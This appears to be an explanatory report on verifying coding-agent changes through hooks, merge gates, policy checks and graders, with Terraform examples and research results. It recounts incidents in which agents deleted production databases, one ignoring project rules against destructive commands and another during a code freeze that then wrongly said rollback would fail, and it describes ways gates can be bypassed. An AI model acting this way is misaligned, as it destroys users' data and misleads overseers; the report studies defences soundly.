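# Checking the meaning of changes made by coding agents: policy checks, second-model review and custom graders

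## Where a coding agent's change can be checked

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot are two widely used examples. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security nonprofit, describes agents that install packages, reach the network and push code on their own. Many developers have also turned off approval prompts, so the agent works with the developer's full permissions.

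Programmers have long had tools that reject malformed code, but for decades people read the code to check whether a well-formed change did what somebody had asked for. Teams now divide that checking among written rules, other models and people.

### From request to production

In an invented but ordinary example, a company keeps thirty days of backups for its staging database, the copy engineers use to try things out. A developer asks an agent to cut the backups to one day to save money. The company manages its databases with Terraform, a tool that reads text files describing servers, networks and databases and makes the real ones match. Engineers call such files infrastructure as code.

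The agent first searches the repository, the shared store of the project's files and their history, for the backup setting. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides an agent's work into three phases that blend together and repeat: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model produces only text. A surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into operations such as reading a file, replacing a line or running a command, and returns each result to the model. Each proposed operation is called an action, and a task can take dozens. Here the agent finds a line that sets retention to 30, proposes changing it to 1, and runs the project's tests, which pass.

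Next the agent opens a pull request, a request to merge its finished edits into the main codebase. The pull request shows the edits as a diff, a line-by-line record of removed and added lines. Automated jobs build the project and run the tests again. A reviewer reads the diff and comments on particular lines, and the author revises the change until the reviewer accepts or rejects it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how this lighter routine developed from formal inspection meetings with assigned roles. After the merge, a deployment system applies the new files to the running systems.

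But the production database takes its backup setting from the same file. Minutes after the merge, production also keeps only one day of backups, and the database service has deleted the older ones.

### The action boundary

The earliest place to check an agent's change is the action boundary, between the agent proposing an action and the action running. Claude Code lets users attach their own checks there, called hooks. In an example from Anthropic's hooks reference page, the agent proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Before running the command, Claude Code passes the tool's name and the full command to a short script written by the user. The script finds `rm -rf` in the text and returns a denial. Claude Code then blocks the command and tells the model why, so that the model can try something else. If the script returns nothing, the command still has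 to pass the ordinary permission rules.

A check at this point can use more than the command. The 2025 version of Anthropic's documentation lists a session identifier, the working directory and the location of the conversation transcript among the fields that every hook receives. A check that reads the transcript can compare an action with the developer's request, but it cannot take into account work that has not happened yet. In the backup example, the check receives the edit from 30 to 1 by itself, before any test has run on it.

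If a hook script crashes, times out or has a mistyped path, Claude Code normally lets the action proceed. An exit code of 1, the conventional Unix signal for failure, does not block the action by itself; the script has to return 2. Users can reverse this default with a setting that blocks the action whenever the hook fails.

Some damage can be prevented only by checking an action before it runs. Claude Code copies each file before editing it so that a user can undo edits, but those copies do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. If an agent deletes a production table from the command line, the deletion happens before any pull request exists and will not appear in the diff.

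### The merge gate

The merge gate is the set of checks that a change must pass before it joins the main codebase. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the checks an administrator can require, including a minimum number of approving reviews, approval from the "code owner" responsible for the affected files, passing results from automated jobs, and a successful deployment to a staging environment. A merge queue can also rerun the required jobs on the change together with the latest main codebase and the changes ahead of it in the queue, since changes that work separately may fail when combined.

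A reviewer at the merge gate has the whole diff, the author's description and the test results. The reviewer also has more time, because a pull request can wait an hour, whereas a slow check at the action boundary leaves the agent idle at every step. The reviewer doesn't have the record of commands the agent ran unless the team saves and attaches it.

The gate itself can be bypassed. GitHub's rules exempt administrators by default. A required job also counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped", so an edit to the conditions under which a test job runs may let a change through without any test passing. That is a good reason to follow GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, which tells reviewers to look at changes to test and build settings before they read any application code.

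The rules on who can approve a change are also shifting. According to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*, a developer who asks Copilot for a pull request must get the required approval from someone else. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approval can now count toward the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths. If they turn it on, a repository that requires one approval can get it from Copilot.

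### Configuration and infrastructure as code

The backup example depends on one number in one file. Teams can release application code gradually, to a few servers or one region at a time, and stop if something breaks. Configuration often skips those stages because running systems read it directly. Willison (2025) quotes the incident report for a June 2025 failure at Google that involved no coding agent. According to the report, engineers had released new code region by region, but a policy record with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and set off the fault.

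Files that control building and testing can take effect even earlier. OWASP asks for extra scrutiny of package install scripts, container definitions and workflow files because machines execute them automatically and with elevated privileges. A harmful edit to a workflow file could therefore run while the pull request is still open. GitHub guards against this by default, running workflows on Copilot's pull requests only after a person starts them. Administrators can turn off this requirement to get test results faster, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

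The other difficulty is that reverting the commit puts the 30 back in the file but doesn't restore the deleted backups. An agent with cloud credentials can also bypass the pull request and its merge gate by running Terraform's `apply` command from the terminal, which changes the live database directly.

### Form and meaning

A format check tests only form, meaning whether the output parses, matches its schema and satisfies the type rules. One example is the `validate` command in HashiCorp's Terraform. The company's *terraform validate command* explains that it tests syntax and internal consistency, including attribute names and value types, without regard to the existing state of the infrastructure. The command accepts the number 1, but it would have rejected the file if the agent had written the word "one" where the setting requires a number.

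A semantic check compares what an action or change would do with what somebody asked for and what is allowed. For the backup task, the check could compare the request with Terraform's preview of the databases Terraform would alter. The request names staging but the preview includes production, so the change would fail the check.

Tests fall somewhere in between, because they run the code but check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Nobody at the imaginary company had written a test about production backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a zero exit status, which a program returns when it ends without error, does not establish that the intended work took place. It proposes looking for direct evidence, such as the expected number of tests in the results.

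Three approaches to semantic checking are in use, and each can operate at either the action boundary or the merge gate:

- A policy check is a rule written as code that gives the same verdict every time on the same input, for instance that no change may cut production backups below seven days.
- A reviewing model is a separate model call that approves, blocks or comments on another model's action or change. The classifier that reviews most actions in Claude Code's "auto" mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, does this job.
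- A custom grader is a procedure, in code or by model, that a team writes for its own codebase to turn an action or change into a score or a pass/fail verdict. Andrea Griffiths of GitHub built one from a personal review checklist, and it blocks the merge when it finds a critical problem.

### Misses and false blocks

Any of these checks can let through a bad action or change, which is a miss, or stop a good one, which is a false block. The hook script described earlier can do both. Its denial in Anthropic's example may well be a false block, because deleting a temporary build directory is usually harmless. A command that deletes the same files without using `rm` would get past the script.

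Suppose a team runs a check on 1,000 actions and then has people label every one of them. The counts here are invented.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Good actions | 19 (false blocks) | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of bad actions that get through, 10 out of 50, or 20%. The false-block rate is the share of good actions that the check stops, 19 out of 950, or 2%. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates, because a check that never blocked anything would be 95% accurate, close to this check's 97.1%.

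When bad actions are rarer, a larger share of blocks are mistakes, even if the false-block rate stays the same. In the table, 19 of the 59 blocked actions were good, about a third. If only 5 actions in 1,000 were bad and both rates stayed the same, the check would block 4 bad actions and about 20 good ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. That many mistaken blocks would give developers a reason to switch the check off.

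Researchers may report the miss rate as the false negative rate or as recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The false-block rate is also called the false positive rate, and specificity is 100% minus that rate. Precision has a different denominator. It is the share of blocked items that were bad, 40 out of 59 in the table. *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, uses the term "over-refusing" for blocking legitimate steps.

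Studies also count outcomes in different units, and figures per run are not comparable with figures per action. Reviewers in the *AgentGuard* study recorded outcomes for each whole agent run, and a single run could handle a dangerous step correctly and then refuse a harmless one. If a check wrongly blocks 2% of good actions and its errors are independent, a run of 50 good actions has about a 64% chance of at least one false block.

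### Review as the bottleneck

Human review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, observes that agents have ended that arrangement: writing has sped up enormously and reading has not. At Meta, changes per developer rose 51% in a year, by the account of Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*

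A late 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Still, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, though 58% said they understand the intent of such code without following every detail.

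CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review as a remedy for a shortage of review capacity, so the 45% figure needs support from other sources. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* provides some. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, the paper estimated that commits, the individual saved changes, rose by a cumulative 180% after developers adopted autonomous agents, while releases rose by only 30%. It attributes the gap to human bottlenecks in general, of which review is one.

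Newman and colleagues studied code review through 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company. Keeping up with the volume of review had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. The response rate was only 9%, however, and people struggling with review may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents who used AI for review thought it had made their reviewing better and faster, but users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than non-users. The interviews suggest that people adopt the tools because they are overloaded, so this correlation is weak evidence that the tools do harm. It is still some evidence that adding an AI reviewer is not enough to clear the review backlog.

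Volume is also easier to measure than correctness. In the same survey, 40% of developers said they now encounter subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, while 26% said they encounter it less often. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations track defects that escape into production. Without that record, a team has little basis for estimating what share of defects its review misses.

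## Why a well-formed change can still be wrong

The imaginary company's backup edit was valid Terraform, but it did something nobody wanted. Most checks on infrastructure code would miss this mistake because they don't take the developer's request as input.

### Six checks on a Terraform change

The checks on a Terraform change form a ladder, in which each check assumes the ones before it and adds something.

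| Check | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parses | The text follows Terraform's grammar | Whether the resources and settings it names exist |
| Matches the schema | The resource types and settings exist, none of the required ones is missing, and values have the right type | Whether the parts of the configuration fit together |
| Passes `validate` | References point to things the files declare, with no circular dependencies | Whether every variable has a value, and what already exists in the cloud |
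| Produces a plan | Terraform can list what it would create, alter and delete | Whether the cloud provider will accept those operations, and whether anyone wants them |
| Applies | The provider carried out the operations | Whether the result is the one the developer wanted |
| Does what the developer asked | The result matches the request | Whether the request was sensible |

The `validate` command covers the first three rows in one run, but a file can fail each for a different reason. A missing brace stops a file from parsing. A file that says `backup_days` parses but fails the schema check, because the setting for keeping database backups on Amazon's cloud is `backup_retention_period`. A database attached to a network that the files never declare can pass the schema check but fail the reference check.

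Planning is the first check that uses information from outside the files. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the real servers, networks and databases it manages. To make a plan, it compares the configuration with the state file and with the settings the cloud provider currently reports, so the same configuration can produce different plans with different state files. The `plan` command succeeds whether the plan would change one label or delete a database, so an automated job that checks only the exit status will pass both.

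Applying a change is a poor time to discover a mistake, because Terraform does not undo completed operations if the provider refuses a later one, for instance because the account has reached a quota. No Terraform command performs the last check in the table, because the request is in a ticket or a chat that Terraform cannot access.

### The deletion at DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. The platform's owner, Grigorev, published a timeline the following week in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. Claude recommended keeping the two sites separate, but he added the second one to the Terraform configuration that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

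1. Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. The agent ran `plan` and then `apply` without it. Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure, so it began to create everything a second time.
2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run. By then some duplicates existed.
3. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder, including its state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive for comparison.
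4. The agent unpacked the archive, and the older state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice. The older file listed the production platform.
5. The agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

According to *Incident 1424* in the AI Incident Database, the command removed the private network, the server cluster, the load balancers, the gateway host, the database and its automated snapshots.

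The `destroy` command deletes whatever the state file lists. Before the agent unpacked the archive, the file listed the duplicates. Afterwards, it listed the production platform, but the text of the command was the same. The command would have passed the first five checks in the table. Terraform had to load a valid configuration before it could run the command, it worked out a list of deletions, and Amazon carried them out. The command would have failed only the comparison with Grigorev's request, which was to delete the duplicates and nothing else.

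The information needed for that comparison was available. Terraform normally lists the deletions and waits for a person to type "yes", but in his timeline Grigorev attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. Even a crude rule, such as "delete nothing that existed before this evening", would have stopped the deletion. The mistaken `apply` an hour earlier was just as valid, and Grigorev caught it only because he read the list and knew that the infrastructure already existed.

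Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console, and they restored the database a day later. One table held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the destructive ones himself. He also turned on deletion protection in Terraform and Amazon's cloud, so an accidental deletion should now fail when Terraform tries to apply it. He points out that someone with command-line access can still turn the protection off.

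### Three facts that were not in the command

Two months later an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a routine task in the staging environment. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. Nothing in that string showed that the volume held production data; that information was in Railway's systems.

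Railway confirms that the request was valid. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, treated the call like one from a deployment script. In both Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts, the token was valid for what the agent did with it, but they disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted to particular operations or environments, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

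Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its reasons, written afterwards at the user's prompting, is weak evidence of what produced the action. The project's rules are better evidence because Crane had written them beforehand. According to Crane, they prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent ran one anyway. Railway later recovered the data and now holds deletions made through its API for 48 hours, as it already did for those made through its dashboard.

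In July 2025, a customer of Replit, Jason Lemkin, declared a code freeze while using the company's coding agent, which builds and hosts applications. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted his production database during the freeze, despite a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. The freeze existed only in the conversation, and the same database command might have been acceptable a week earlier, so checking the command alone could not have shown whether it was allowed.

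Fortune (2025) adds that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work, and that he then recovered the data himself. An agent's report on the damage may need checking as much as the action that caused it. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and adding a "planning-only" mode, which lets the software enforce a freeze instead of relying on the agent to follow an instruction in the chat.

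Amazon disputes the usual account of the December 2025 outage in AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud. According to GeekWire's summary of the original Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or with manual work. It said the disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

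No format check could have detected how broad that role's permissions were, because a deletion command looks the same whether the account running it can reach a test system or a live one. Amazon sells Kiro and has an obvious interest in blaming the permissions, but its explanation is compatible with the newspaper's. Broad permissions explain why the deletion went through, but not why the agent chose it. One of Amazon's new safeguards is mandatory peer review before anyone gets production access, so a second person now reviews the access needed to run such a command.

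### How often valid Terraform misses the request

Four incidents show that valid commands can do serious damage, but not how often valid output is wrong. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) measured that rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *IaC Generation with LLMs*. They used 458 tasks from IaC-Eval, a benchmark that pairs a written request for Amazon infrastructure with coded rules for what a correct answer must contain. The model wrote a Terraform file for each request. The researchers ran Terraform's technical checks against software that imitates Amazon's cloud, then applied the rules to the files that passed.

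| Outcome | Files | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the technical checks | 288 | 62.9% |
| Passed the technical checks, failed the rules on intent | 46 | 10.0% |
| Passed both | 124 | 27.1% |

So 46 of the 170 technically valid files, or 27%, did not do what the request asked according to the rules.

The researchers then sorted the errors into a taxonomy and found that the technical errors were quite unlike the intent errors. The 288 technical failures produced 774 error messages, of which 94.5% concerned the schema. The most common error, with 326 cases, was a setting that the resource does not allow. The researchers searched the change history of Terraform's Amazon plug-in and found that about 95% of those settings had apparently never existed. A program can catch an invented setting by looking it up. The 42 intent errors they classified mostly involved real resources, and a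 list of valid resources can't show which one the user meant. Of these files, 14 used a resource that did not fit the request, 12 left out a necessary one, 10 used an outdated one, and 6 configured the right one incorrectly.

The worked examples also show how hard it is to grade intent. One request was for a "serverless" cluster of Kafka, a messaging system, with three broker nodes. Users of Amazon's serverless version cannot choose the broker nodes, so the request was contradictory, and the model produced an ordinary cluster. Another request was for a "WebServer" environment, and the model left out the line that sets the tier to WebServer. Terraform uses WebServer when that line is missing, so the check probably rejected a file that would have done what the user wanted. Before running the study, the researchers had corrected 117 of the 458 sets of rules because they contained errors or were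 too strict. Given these problems, the 27% is best read as a rough estimate.

Nekrasov and colleagues next gave the model structured documentation of Amazon's resources. The share of files passing the technical checks rose from 37.1% to 75.3%, and overall success rose from 27.1% to 62.6%. By those figures, valid files that missed the request rose from 10.0% to 12.7% of all tasks, because many more files were valid. Their share of failures rose from about one in seven to one in three. As agents get better at Terraform's schema, format checks will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

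*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, August 2026) tests newer models but does not check whether the output matches the user's intent. Seven models each attempted 17 tasks, with six versions of each prompt and five attempts per version, for a total of 510 outputs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the most outputs pass `validate`, with 435, but only 318 of those produced a plan, or 62% of its 510 outputs. Claude Opus 4 had fewer valid outputs, 410, but 363 of them produced a plan.

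Across all seven models, 346 of the 413 planning failures occurred because the file declared a variable and nothing supplied its value. This is a fairly mild fault, since developers often keep such values in a separate file, which the benchmark did not provide. Showing GPT-5.4 an example configuration reduced its successful plans from 185 to 133, because the example's modular style encouraged the model to declare variables without default values. A plan can therefore fail only because some information was missing, and it can succeed even if it includes deleting the wrong database.

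Vargas and colleagues also ran two security scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the valid files. WizardCoder, a smaller open model, produced 397 valid files, none of which passed Checkov. When Claude Opus 4 was given detailed security instructions, 124 of its 134 valid files passed Trivy but only 31 passed Checkov. A file passed Checkov only if it had no findings. The most frequent findings were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in another region, both of which many teams omit on purpose. The results are therefore good evidence that validity does not predict compliance with a given set of rules, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the files were.

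### What passing tests leave out

Terraform files often lack tests. Application code usually has them, but they miss some cases. For example, a test may check that a discount code lowers the price but not what happens when a customer enters it twice.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the gap between passing tests and satisfying the people who maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, in which an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models. Most of these patches had passed the tests. To see how consistent the reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell the reviewers who or what had written each patch.

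The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR rescaled the acceptance rates to make 68% count as 100%. On that scale, a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below their test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

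Not all of the rejected half were broken. The main reasons maintainers gave for rejecting patches ranged from poor style to damage to other code to failure to fix the issue. Only the more serious problems count as misses by the tests, which were not written to judge style. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its passing patches also drew more complaints that they did not solve the problem. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figure of one half should not be applied to the agents of late 2026.

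More thorough tests would close part of the gap. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that on 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, agents could pass without addressing the issue. That is far below METR's half, partly because maintainers also judge things that tests do not cover. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a pull request may have this problem because they were written to confirm one particular solution. In a small METR sample, the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 issues.

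Tests of a program's current behaviour can't detect every valid objection to a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task that asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text as if every line had gone through the function. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of each long warning would move. The project's maintainer had required the function to be used correctly before the change could be merged.

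FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades patches on both tests and merge conditions that maintainers wrote. In June 2026, the best score on its main set of 100 tasks was 34.3%, for Claude Opus 4.8. By October, LLM Reference listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on a revised version. Models appear to be improving at meeting these conditions too, though the revision makes the two scores hard to compare exactly.

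Agents often write the tests as well as the code, and those tests may check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 edits to test files in pull requests from five coding agents. In 80.2% of the edits, explicit assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one, were weak or missing. A test without assertions can still catch a crash, but it will pass when the code returns the wrong answer. A team that counts new test files as evidence of checking would overestimate how much was checked.

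*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a related problem in changes that agents made to speed up software. Only one fix in nine included a speed test. For most of the merged fixes, the tests also passed on the old, slow code, as expected of tests that check only whether the program still works. For 30 merged fixes, the researchers measured speed at three workload sizes and generated extra tests for the changed lines. Eight fixes were slower than the original code at one of the sizes. In 14, the extra tests revealed a change in behaviour that the pull request had not mentioned.

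FrontierCode checks for empty tests by running the agent's new tests on the code as it was before the fix. If they pass there too, they provide no evidence that the fix works. Any team can add this step to its merge gate for bug fixes, although it would not have revealed the unmentioned changes in behaviour.

Problems also turn up after human review and merging. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, though the comparison cannot rule out that agents and people worked on different kinds of task. At merge time, the agent changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as those that did not, which makes it hard to design a merge gate that catches them. Within a repository, the clearest warning sign was the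 number of commits in the pull request.

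## Policy checks that run as code

Policy checks are rules written as code, such as the crude rule of a few lines that would have saved the DataTalks.Club database. They usually finish in milliseconds, so a team can run them before every action an agent takes. Choosing which facts to test is harder than writing or running the checks.

### Trigger, predicate and response

A rule has three parts. Its trigger selects the actions it applies to, its predicate is the condition it tests, and its response is what happens when the condition holds. As a response, the software around the agent can block the action, ask a person, or return advice for the agent's next attempt. If the condition does not hold, the action goes ahead. In the hook script described earlier, the trigger is any shell command, the predicate is whether the command contains `rm -rf`, and the response is a denial with a reason.

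*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a small language for such rules. A rule is a triple, *r* = (*η*, *P*, *E*), where *η* is the triggering event, *P* is a set of predicates and *E* is a sequence of responses. Each predicate takes the user's instruction and the agent's history so far, including its proposed action, and returns true or false. The agent violates the rule if *η* occurs while every predicate in *P* is true, and AgentSpec then carries out the responses in *E* in order. Together the predicates describe the forbidden situation, so adding one makes the rule narrower.

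One of AgentSpec's published rules covers agents that write and run Python. A call to the Python interpreter triggers it, and it has two predicates: the program requests a page from a site outside a trusted list, and the program writes content out. A four-line program that downloads a page from a site not on the list and prints it satisfies both, so AgentSpec asks the user before running it.

AgentSpec has four possible responses to a broken rule. It can ask the user, end the task, run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or prompt the agent's own model for a corrected plan, naming the rule it broke. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes ending the whole task from refusing one action while the agent continues with the rest of its plan. Refusing one action is less disruptive, but it can leave a job half done if later steps depend on the refused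 one.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run Python in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91%, consistent with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs as the user would and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm even though the instructions were chosen to be risky.

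The 91% figure probably overstates how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote them from the same risk descriptions that defined the test. The coding test also contained no ordinary programming tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would wrongly block everyday work. The speed result is easier to accept. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds on average, in agent runs that lasted about 25 seconds.

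### A rule that reads a Terraform plan

Matching the text of a command works badly for Terraform because the same command can be harmless or destructive. It is better to check the plan, which Terraform can save to a file and print as structured data with one entry for each resource. Each entry gives the resource's type, its address (its name in the configuration) and the actions planned for it. The following rule checks the entries and blocks the deletion of any database not on an approved list.

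```
approved = ["aws_db_instance.scratch"]

WHEN someone asks to apply a saved plan            # trigger

  for each entry in plan.resource_changes:
      if entry.type is "aws_db_instance"           # predicate
         and entry.actions includes "delete"
         and entry.address is not in approved:

            BLOCK, and return                      # response
              "This plan deletes " + entry.address +
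              ", which is not on the approved list."

  ALLOW
```

Suppose the company has a production database, a staging database and a scratch database that engineers delete every week. Only the scratch database is on the approved list.

In the first plan, an agent removes the scratch database and cuts the retention period for the staging database's backups from thirty days to one. In the second, an agent tidies the code by renaming the production database's entry from `production` to `main`. Terraform identifies a resource by its address, so unless the files record that the resource has moved, Terraform plans to delete the old database and create an empty one under the new name.

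| Plan | Entry | Planned action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up | `aws_db_instance.scratch` | delete | On the approved list, so the rule continues |
| Clean-up | `aws_db_instance.staging` | update | Not a deletion, so the rule ends and allows the plan |
| Renaming | `aws_db_instance.production` | delete | Not on the list, so the rule blocks the plan |
| Renaming | `aws_db_instance.main` | create | The rule has already stopped |

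The message includes the database's name, so the agent can see what went wrong. The agent can then add a line recording the move and make a new plan, and this time Terraform will keep the existing database.

The same rule would have allowed the change that caused the company to lose its production backups, because that change updated a database rather than deleting one. Catching it requires another rule, such as the earlier one that requires production backups to be kept for at least seven days. The rule also misses Amazon's clustered databases, which have a different resource type. A rule's author has to think of each case, and the output doesn't show which ones the author forgot.

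The trigger also has gaps, because an agent could run `terraform destroy`, or delete the database with Amazon's command-line tool, without asking to apply a saved plan. Giving the cloud credentials only to an automated job that runs the rule and then applies the plan is a better defence than a longer list of forbidden commands. The job should apply the exact file it checked, since a new plan made a minute later could contain something else. The agent should not be able to edit the approved list. With that arrangement, the rule would have stopped the DataTalks.Club deletion, provided the course platform's database was not on the approved list.

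### Rules that depend on earlier actions

Checking the Terraform rule requires only the plan, but other rules depend on what the agent has already done. For example, a policy may forbid `git push` to a shared repository until the agent has run a security scan, so checking the command alone isn't enough.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool for rules of this sort. FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards from it and collects everything the action could depend on. It then checks those facts against the team's rules, which are written in the database query language Datalog. FORGE blocks the action if any rule denies it, even if another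 rule allows it. If no rule reaches a verdict, FORGE applies a default.

The researchers connected FORGE to GitHub's Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor and wrote a rule that denies a push if any recent edit isn't covered by a security scan. A scan covers an edit if it passed, came after the edit, and depends on it. In their walk-through, a user asks the agent to add a search feature to a small web service.

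1. The agent writes a database query that inserts the user's search text directly into the command, so a malicious user could run database commands of their own. This flaw is called SQL injection. The unit tests pass because none of them tries it.
2. The agent proposes `git push origin main`. FORGE receives the command before it runs.
3. FORGE follows the graph back from the push, finds the edit and finds no later scan. It blocks the push.
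4. The denial tells the agent that static analysis is required before a push and suggests calling the scanner, `sast_scan`, on all recent changes.
5. The agent runs the scanner, which reports the injection flaw.
6. The agent rewrites the query safely and scans again. This scan passes, as does a separate scan for leaked passwords and keys. The agent repeats the push, and FORGE allows it.

The rule forces the agent to run a tool that can find SQL injection, and the denial names the tool. The rule itself contains nothing about SQL. The scan must come after the edits, so an agent cannot pass by scanning a clean repository and then editing it. A companion rule blocks further edits once the unscanned ones exceed 1,000 lines, so that problems are found while the agent can still easily trace them.

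This example is a demonstration and doesn't include a count of how often it works. A team would also need to check the details it relies on. FORGE detects a push by looking for the words `git push` in the command, so a script that pushes under another name could go undetected. The printed rule detects a passing scan by looking for the letters "PASS" in the result. Unless the scanner's format prevents it, a failed scan that quoted a variable called `DB_PASSWORD` would count as a pass. The rule also misses any flaw that the scanner misses.

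Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on other kinds of agent. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in emails and documents to redirect an assistant. The researchers ran two sets of rules on the same engine, and both cut successful attacks from 14.1% of runs to below 1%. But the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed fell from 83.7% without rules to 62.5% under the looser set and 33.2% under the stricter one. The stricter set refused any consequential action once the assistant had read untrusted content. Under the looser set, the decision also depended on whether the user had asked for the particular action. The engine was equally reliable with both sets, and the difference in completed tasks came from what the researchers had chosen to forbid.

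### Permitted sequences and narrow questions

FORGE's users write a policy before the agent starts, and it applies to every task. That suits a rule like "scan before pushing", but it suits a rule about deletions less well, because deleting a database may be what the user asked for in one task and a serious mistake in another.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that makes a new policy for each request. A model writes the policy from the user's prompt and the documentation of the available tools before the agent begins. The model sees no emails, web pages or files at this stage, so hostile text in them cannot influence the rules. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on every tool call.

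A policy in Sapien describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, much as a regular expression describes permitted strings of text. It can require one call before another, offer a choice, allow repetition, or let two subtasks mix their steps in any order. It can save the result of one call and use it to test a later one. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the invoices first, fixes the recipient as Acme and checks the amount against what the agent read. The policy blocks any payment call that breaks one of these rules.

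Some requests rely on a document for the details. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the first policy permits only fetching the list. Sapien then uses the list to generate rules for the remaining steps. The researchers argue that the user has chosen to delegate to it. This is reasonable for a private list, but a coding agent told to fix whatever a public bug report describes would get its permissions from text written by a stranger.

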